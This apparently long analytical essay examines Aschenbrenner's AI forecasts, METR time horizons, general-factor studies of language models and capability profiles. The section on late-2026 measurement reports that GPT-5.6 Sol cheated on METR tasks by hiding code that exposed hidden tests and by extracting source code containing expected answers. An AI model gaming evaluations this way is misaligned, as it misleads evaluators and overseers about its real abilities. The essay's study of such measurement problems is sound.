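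"Another jump like that" can mean another 13 years or an equal gain in ability. Another 13 years would take the models from age 17 to 30, which is a small step on general tests. An equal gain in ability would be enormous. Reading gains from kindergarten to twelfth grade add up to about 5.3 standard deviations, not counting the growth from age four to six. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 20 million is 5.3 standard deviations above the average twelfth-grader. Neither the curve nor the sum is reliable at such distances, but about 2% of American adults have a doctorate, so this person is much rarer than a PhD. Aschenbrenner forecasts models that outperform "PhDs and the best experts in a field", which covers both meanings, because an ordinary PhD is close to what 13 more years might produce and the best experts are closer to the one in 20 million.

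He relies on the larger meaning later in the essay, when he predicts one more such jump on top of expert-level AI, from more than 5 OOMs of algorithmic gains within about a year. He expects the new systems might be as far above us as we are above an elementary schooler. If the jump were counted in years of age from 30, they would be equivalent to people aged 39 to 46, who are not that far above people of 30.

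### Leaving out the ages

Aschenbrenner could drop the comparisons to people of different ages and keep most of his forecast. He could say that models have improved with every order of magnitude of effective compute and that more orders of magnitude are coming. GPT-4 already did about as well on the bar exam as a middling new lawyer, so models would need a much smaller jump than the one from preschooler to high schooler to outscore PhDs on tests.

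In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that Claude 3 Opus got about 60% on GPQA and PhDs in the field about 80%, and that he expected the benchmark to fall "in the next generation or two". Three months later, OpenAI reported that o1 had scored higher on GPQA than the PhDs the company recruited.

Benchmark scores have kept rising since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the newer version of the test of everyday computer tasks, at about 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, from earlier that year, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes a task.

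This version of the argument is much harder to attack, but it also predicts less. A score can't rise above 100%, and we can't use GPQA results to predict how long a model that beats the PhDs on the test will take to be able to do a PhD's work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the index is harder to interpret because Epoch doesn't tie it to anything outside the benchmarks.

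### Minutes as a unit

METR bases its time horizon on something outside the benchmark, the time people take to do a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a set of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the current version has 228 tasks, and METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of them because it had no usable timings.

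For each model, METR then fits a curve,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person *t* minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

*t* = 2^(α/β)

GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. These times measure task difficulty, and GPT-5 usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

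Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's estimates that they doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (95% confidence interval 162 to 223) and have doubled every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161).

This scale can test Aschenbrenner's fourth claim directly, though only with old data. METR (2026) left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when it moved to its current set of tasks, because running them would have required large changes to the supporting software. In METR's original 2025 paper, GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds and GPT-4 about 5 minutes, a 150-fold increase. Another 150-fold increase would give about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview passed that in the spring of 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. By this measure, the second jump came more than a year and a half before Aschenbrenner's deadline.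 The GPT-2 figure is unreliable, however, because few tasks worth testing take two seconds.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Measuring tasks in minutes has the same problem as measuring ability in school years, though it is milder. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead refitted the data from 26 models allowing difficulty to rise with length in any smooth way.

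They found that difficulty for the models rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes people, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than METR's did.

Going from 5 minutes to 12 hours takes about seven doublings, and more than two of those, from 5 to 30 minutes, fall in the flat stretch, where progress was easy. The first jump, from 2 seconds to 5 minutes, mostly missed that stretch. The second jump was therefore probably less difficult than the first, perhaps by as much as a third. This comparison is possible with time horizons but not with age labels.

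Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) does. It proposes that the same data fit a curve that eventually flattens. METR replies that growth has shown no sign of slowing, and that the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data change the predicted ceiling enormously. Results since February have supported METR's position, but they can't settle where a ceiling would be.

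The speed of progress also depends on what the models are allowed to do. *Think Fast* (2026) found that when models can't write out their reasoning, their time horizons doubled every 373 days, compared with 182 days for METR's agents. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the recent speed comes from reasoning at length and using tools, which Aschenbrenner would count as unhobbling.

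### What the horizon could measure by late 2026

METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and several models have reached that range. Cheating has also become a problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The result depended so heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts that no single figure would have been informative.

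Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a title that continues by saying the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Drawing partly on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR had added longer tasks, that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that the models still fell short of people on work that needs judgement and has no checkable answer.

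These figures allow a forecast in hours. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the best models to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work, by the end of 2027. With the slower doubling time of 196 days, they would reach five or six weeks. Aschenbrenner expected an agent that could work on a problem "independently for weeks", so even the slower trend would meet his expectation.

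But a horizon of weeks would not mean the model could take over a month of someone's job. METR compares its horizons to what a new hire or freelancer with no background knowledge can do in that time. Its tasks are also tidier than most work, and models did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

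### A year before the deadline

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it could still prove right or wrong. The dates he gave for some of his other predictions have passed. He wrote that machines would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and they did so on exams.

OpenAI's training compute has not grown the way Aschenbrenner described. Epoch AI estimated in autumn 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. Epoch thought OpenAI had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra reinforcement learning, and expected compute to rise again with GPT-6. The old trend held elsewhere. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 12 to 60 times the compute Aschenbrenner gives for GPT-4. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year would have meant about 15 times.

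So the numbered generations no longer mark equal steps in compute, if they ever did. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at most things with less training compute, which would count against a forecast based on raw compute. It is compatible with a forecast based on effective compute, because GPT-5's results can be taken as a sign that the methods improved a lot. But then effective compute is partly a measurement of the performance it is supposed to predict, and it is hard to imagine a good model that would count against the third claim.

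He did expect something like this. He cited a study of the board game Hex in which 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play made up for 1 order of magnitude less in training. He guessed that letting models use 4 orders of magnitude more computation to think before answering might be worth 3 orders of magnitude more in training. The reasoning models that followed took roughly this approach, and it worked.

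The evidence on the work itself points both ways. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, that threshold means roughly that the model helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant. That is far beyond GPT-4, and closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than most people expected in 2024. Kannegieter pointed out at the time that surveyed AI researchers saw an even chance of work like their own being automated only by about 2060, a date that now looks far too late.

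Data from inside AI companies show less progress than the benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the difference to benchmarks leaving out messy tasks that a program can't grade. The comparison covers only four months and includes little data from Anthropic, so the slower growth may not last or may not be general. It is consistent with the two rejected papers, in which agents ran the experiments well but misjudged what to do with the results.

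OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline. If it succeeds, his date will have been almost exactly right, but the preschooler comparison will have had very little to do with that.

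## Can a single level describe a model's abilities?

Aschenbrenner called GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and Altman called it a college student. On the bar exam it did about as well as a middling new lawyer. It performed like a 20-year-old on CogLM and a six-year-old on Kosinski's false-belief stories, and it did no better than guessing on a mathematics contest for tenth-graders. One person would be unlikely to produce all these results. Each comparison may fairly describe how GPT-4 did on one kind of test, but it misleads when people use it to predict how GPT-4 will do on everything else, as they usually can with children.

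### What a child's age is good for

Someone who hears that a visitor is a typical ten-year-old can guess, without testing her, that she reads long stories, can't do calculus and needs a lift home. The guess works because children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and because all their abilities grow at the same time.

Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, noticed the overlap between abilities in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability explained it. Psychologists call this the general factor, or *g*. Suppose that in a group of ten-year-olds, scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and block puzzles all have a correlation of 0.49 with one another. (At 0, one score is no help in predicting another, and at 1 the prediction is perfect.) We can reproduce this by assuming that each child has some level of *g* and that

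score = 0.7 × *g* + a part specific to that test

where we measure everything in standard deviations from the ten-year-old average. Two tests then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and *g* accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance, meaning the differences between children on each test. The real figures are close to this. The average correlation between people's scores on mental tests is 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*.

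Knowing a child's score in one subject only slightly improves a prediction of her score in another. If a ten-year-old scores 115 for vocabulary on the IQ scale, the best guess for her arithmetic is about 107. The typical error of that guess is 13 points, compared with 15 for someone who knows only her age. Most of what can be predicted about her arithmetic comes from her age. By the school norms that Hill and colleagues published, the average second-grader is about 2.5 standard deviations ahead of the average kindergartner in reading and 2.2 ahead in mathematics.

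Even with people, a single age can mislead. In Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, language is often much stronger than spatial ability. Ursula Bellugi, who studied it at the Salk Institute, described a teenager who could talk fluently about elephants but drew one as a set of unconnected parts. An age halfway between her speech and her drawing would describe neither. Doctors also used to tell families that an adult with an intellectual disability had the mind of a six-year-old, even if she had a job and thirty years of memories.

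### Treating models as pupils

Researchers can look for a general factor in models by treating each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues believed their 2023 paper, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, was the first to try this, and Ilić and Gignac followed with a much larger sample. Newer analyses include Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

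| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | one factor: 66% |
| Epoch AI | not stated | up to 39 | one component: about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | one factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | one component: 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable because Epoch and Krakauer used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, and it counts some test-specific differences as general. In the example with three tests, it would give 66% instead of 49%. The general factor in models still looks at least as strong as the one in people. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

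The choice of tests probably explains part of that. Nine of their 12 scores came from one set of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. The three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the factor, so they did not call it "artificial general intelligence".

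Burnell and colleagues used a wider set of tests and found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word of ordinary text. Models trained further to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at prediction, a change that a single level can't describe. But 29 models are few for this method, and the statistical fit was poor, although a second method produced much the same three groups. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to the tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling a set of tests that covers most of human ability. Nobody has done this for models, which may need different tests, just as children and adults do.

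These samples also mix models of very different strength, which is another reason to expect a strong factor. In a school with equal numbers of kindergartners and second-graders, reading and mathematics might have a correlation of 0.5 within each grade but about 0.79 across the whole school, because the second-graders are ahead in both subjects. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on different benchmarks, but warns that this mixing affects its figure too, since models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. Most of Ilić and Gignac's models were recent, but they differed greatly in size, and larger ones tended to have higher general scores. The figures for people usually come from people of similar age, so a fair comparison would use models of one generation.

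Krakauer split his models by release period. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. He suggests that the newer models are specialising. That may be true, but with completely random scores for four models on four tests, the leading component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance. Krakauer himself says the sample is too small to confirm a split.

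### Why the scores move together

Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that test scores will correlate even without a single underlying ability, if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them.

The same disagreement has come up over models. Epoch AI's analysis describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

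Its evidence for the contingent world is the second component in the data, which is much smaller than the first. Models that score high on it are good at tasks requiring many actions on a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write software, and this apparently didn't make Claude exceptional at mathematics. According to the analysis, this evidence is weak because the component is barely larger than one would find in random data.

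The age comparison only works in something like the deep world. If GPT-4's exam scores came from a general ability, we could reasonably expect that ability to help in an office job. But if developers had to pay for each skill separately, the scores would be little evidence of skills that nobody had paid for.

### A ranking of models is not an age

Suppose there is a strong general factor after all. It would let us rank models against each other, and Epoch's Capabilities Index does this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, assuming that a model's expected score on each one follows

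score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half of it right. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and compare models that never took the same test.

Epoch AI's index has been useful for tracking progress. Epoch found that the best score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models not trained to reason at length. But GPT-5's score of about 150 is unrelated to an IQ of 150, because the numbers depend on which two models Epoch uses to fix the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that the size of the steps also depends on the modelling assumptions,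 as it does with IQ.

A person may not fit anywhere on a scale that ranks models perfectly. I made up the scores in this table for the models and the person.

| | Science questions (%) | Following tangled lines (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 25 |
| Person without science training | 34 | 95 |

The models' scores on the science and line-following tests have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. The person does slightly better than Model A on the science test but far better than Model C at following lines. If models kept improving along the same path, one would need to get an impossible 300% of the science questions right to match her at following lines.

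*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, added groups of people to Epoch's framework as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked as more capable than experts with PhDs. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that are easy for people but used to be hard for models, and the method gives a lot of credit for passing a test that models fail.

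After the researchers removed eight of these benchmarks, the groups fell into the expected order. On the remaining technical and scientific tests, models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. So this scale can assign a model a human level only without the tests on which the comparison fails.

At least part of the odd result comes from missing data, because the experts had not been given most of the easy tests. When the researchers assumed that experts would get full marks on tests where average people scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average group, though the average group's score was still too high. Each group has only a few scores, so it is hard to say how much of the problem would remain with complete data.

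### The jagged frontier

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". It comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it.

One set of 18 tasks involved inventing a new shoe and planning its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality. Another task was to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong answer, so consultants had to read the interviews carefully to get it right. Of the consultants without AI, 84% answered correctly, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely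 to do so.

Both kinds of work are normal for a consultant, and neither looks much harder than the other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks inside it and others that seem about as difficult outside. They picked the brand task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are. It does show that professionals couldn't always tell when a task was outside the frontier.

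Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, began using "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for models that solved complex mathematics problems but wrongly identified 9.11 as larger than 9.9. He contrasted them with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving improve together from birth to adulthood. Hassabis, who rejected the "PhD-level" label for much the same reason, also uses "jagged intelligence" for systems that can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in school mathematics.

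Some of the unevenness probably comes from the training data. The web has far more text about constitutional law than about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, because nobody needs to write about that. A model learns law in more detail than most lawyers do, but may have little to draw on for a question any driver could answer. Uneven training data would also explain why models solved letter puzzles in the Latin alphabet but not in an invented one.

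Developers add to this unevenness when they train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Karpathy argued in 2025 that models improve fastest on tasks that can be checked this way. Mathematics and programming have many such tasks, but no program can judge whether a research idea is worth another month of work, which is consistent with the two rejected papers. If Karpathy is right, progress will be slowest on tasks that no program can check.

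Models' reliance on text is another cause, and it probably explains much of their trouble with spelling and with BabyVision's tangled lines. These weaknesses may be easier to fix than the others, since developers can train models on more images or let them use a program.

The term "jagged" is arguably unfair to models, because human abilities can look uneven too. A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but needs a minute to multiply 17 by 24, which might seem very uneven compared with a calculator's performance. Human abilities seem even to us because we measure difficulty by what people find hard. This is a good reason not to treat jaggedness as a defect, but it doesn't support the age comparison, because an age refers to a stage of human development.

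### Reporting a profile

If one number leaves out too much, researchers can report several. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis of people's test scores. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

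| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is much more informative than an age. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, the ability to learn something from recent experience and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength masks a weakness. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work can reread all its notes, but this takes a lot of computation and stops working when weeks of material pile up. Aschenbrenner would probably call adding the notes unhobbling, but on Hendrycks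 and colleagues' view the model still lacks the ability to store memories.

The total brings back the problem that the profile was meant to solve. A model with full marks everywhere except in storing memories would get 90%, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) suggests changing the average instead, so that weak areas count for more. One way to do this is

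total = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where each *x* is the score on one ability and *p* = 1 gives the ordinary average. With *p* = ½, GPT-5 drops from 57% to 49% and GPT-4 from 27% to 15%. As *p* approaches zero, any model with a zero in one area gets zero overall. Nothing in the data says which *p* is right.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that, although the theory behind the test is well established, the people applying it to machines still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the areas and combine them. It is also unclear whether the theory's categories suit models. Psychologists found them by studying how people differ, and working memory is a separate category partly because people have so little of it.

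Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 sets of grading rules for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), covering demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o then rated every test question from 0 to 5 on each of these 18 scales, as *Scales++* (2025) explains. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, much like METR's time horizon.

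Unlike a benchmark score, the profile can predict results on new questions once somebody has rated them. Zhou and colleagues reported predicting whether a model would answer correctly with about 88% accuracy. That is good, though a model that gets most questions right is easy to predict. The scales also depend on the quality of the ratings. GPT-4o rates questions by rules that people wrote, and a question that looks easy to people, such as counting the letter b in "blueberry", can be hard for a model for reasons the rules don't cover.

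Neither method produces an age. Researchers could give the same tests to children of different ages and look for the profile closest to GPT-5's, but no child combines an educated adult's reading ability with an inability to retain anything new, as GPT-5 does.

### Is the profile evening out?

Many of the best-known gaps have closed or nearly closed. Models went from failing the ARC puzzles to solving nearly all of them, and from far below adults on BabyVision to within a few points, at least when they can use Python. An optimist could say that jaggedness is temporary. As models improve, more of their weak areas will rise above human level, and the remaining unevenness will stop mattering to users because even the models' weaker abilities will exceed their own.

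The scores in *A Definition of AGI* support this only in part. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas and GPT-5 in only one. But the spread of each model's scores grew slightly between the two, from a standard deviation of 27 percentage points to 31, because GPT-5 also gained a lot where GPT-4 was already fairly strong. The real spread was probably wider, since the test gives no credit beyond the level of a proficient adult and so doesn't measure how far GPT-5's knowledge exceeded it.

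New tests reveal more than old ones because developers have had no chance to train for them. Models that had nearly mastered the original ARC puzzles failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, which looks more like the contingent world. But the best model closed more than half of the gap within six months, whereas earlier gaps had lasted years. A model's abilities can stay uneven while each gap closes faster than the last.

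*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), also from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, is the most direct attempt to track the gaps. It replaces the single scale with four, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. In late August 2026, the best models were probably ahead of every group of people, including experts, on science. On abstract puzzles, they were probably ahead of average people but behind experts, whom they would pass in spring 2027 if the trend held.

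These estimates are shaky. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the researchers had to make assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill. That assumption is sensible for people, and it is also what makes a child's age informative. In four of ten runs, the method produced a different answer, in which the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. None of the four scales measures whether a model can learn something and still know it days later.
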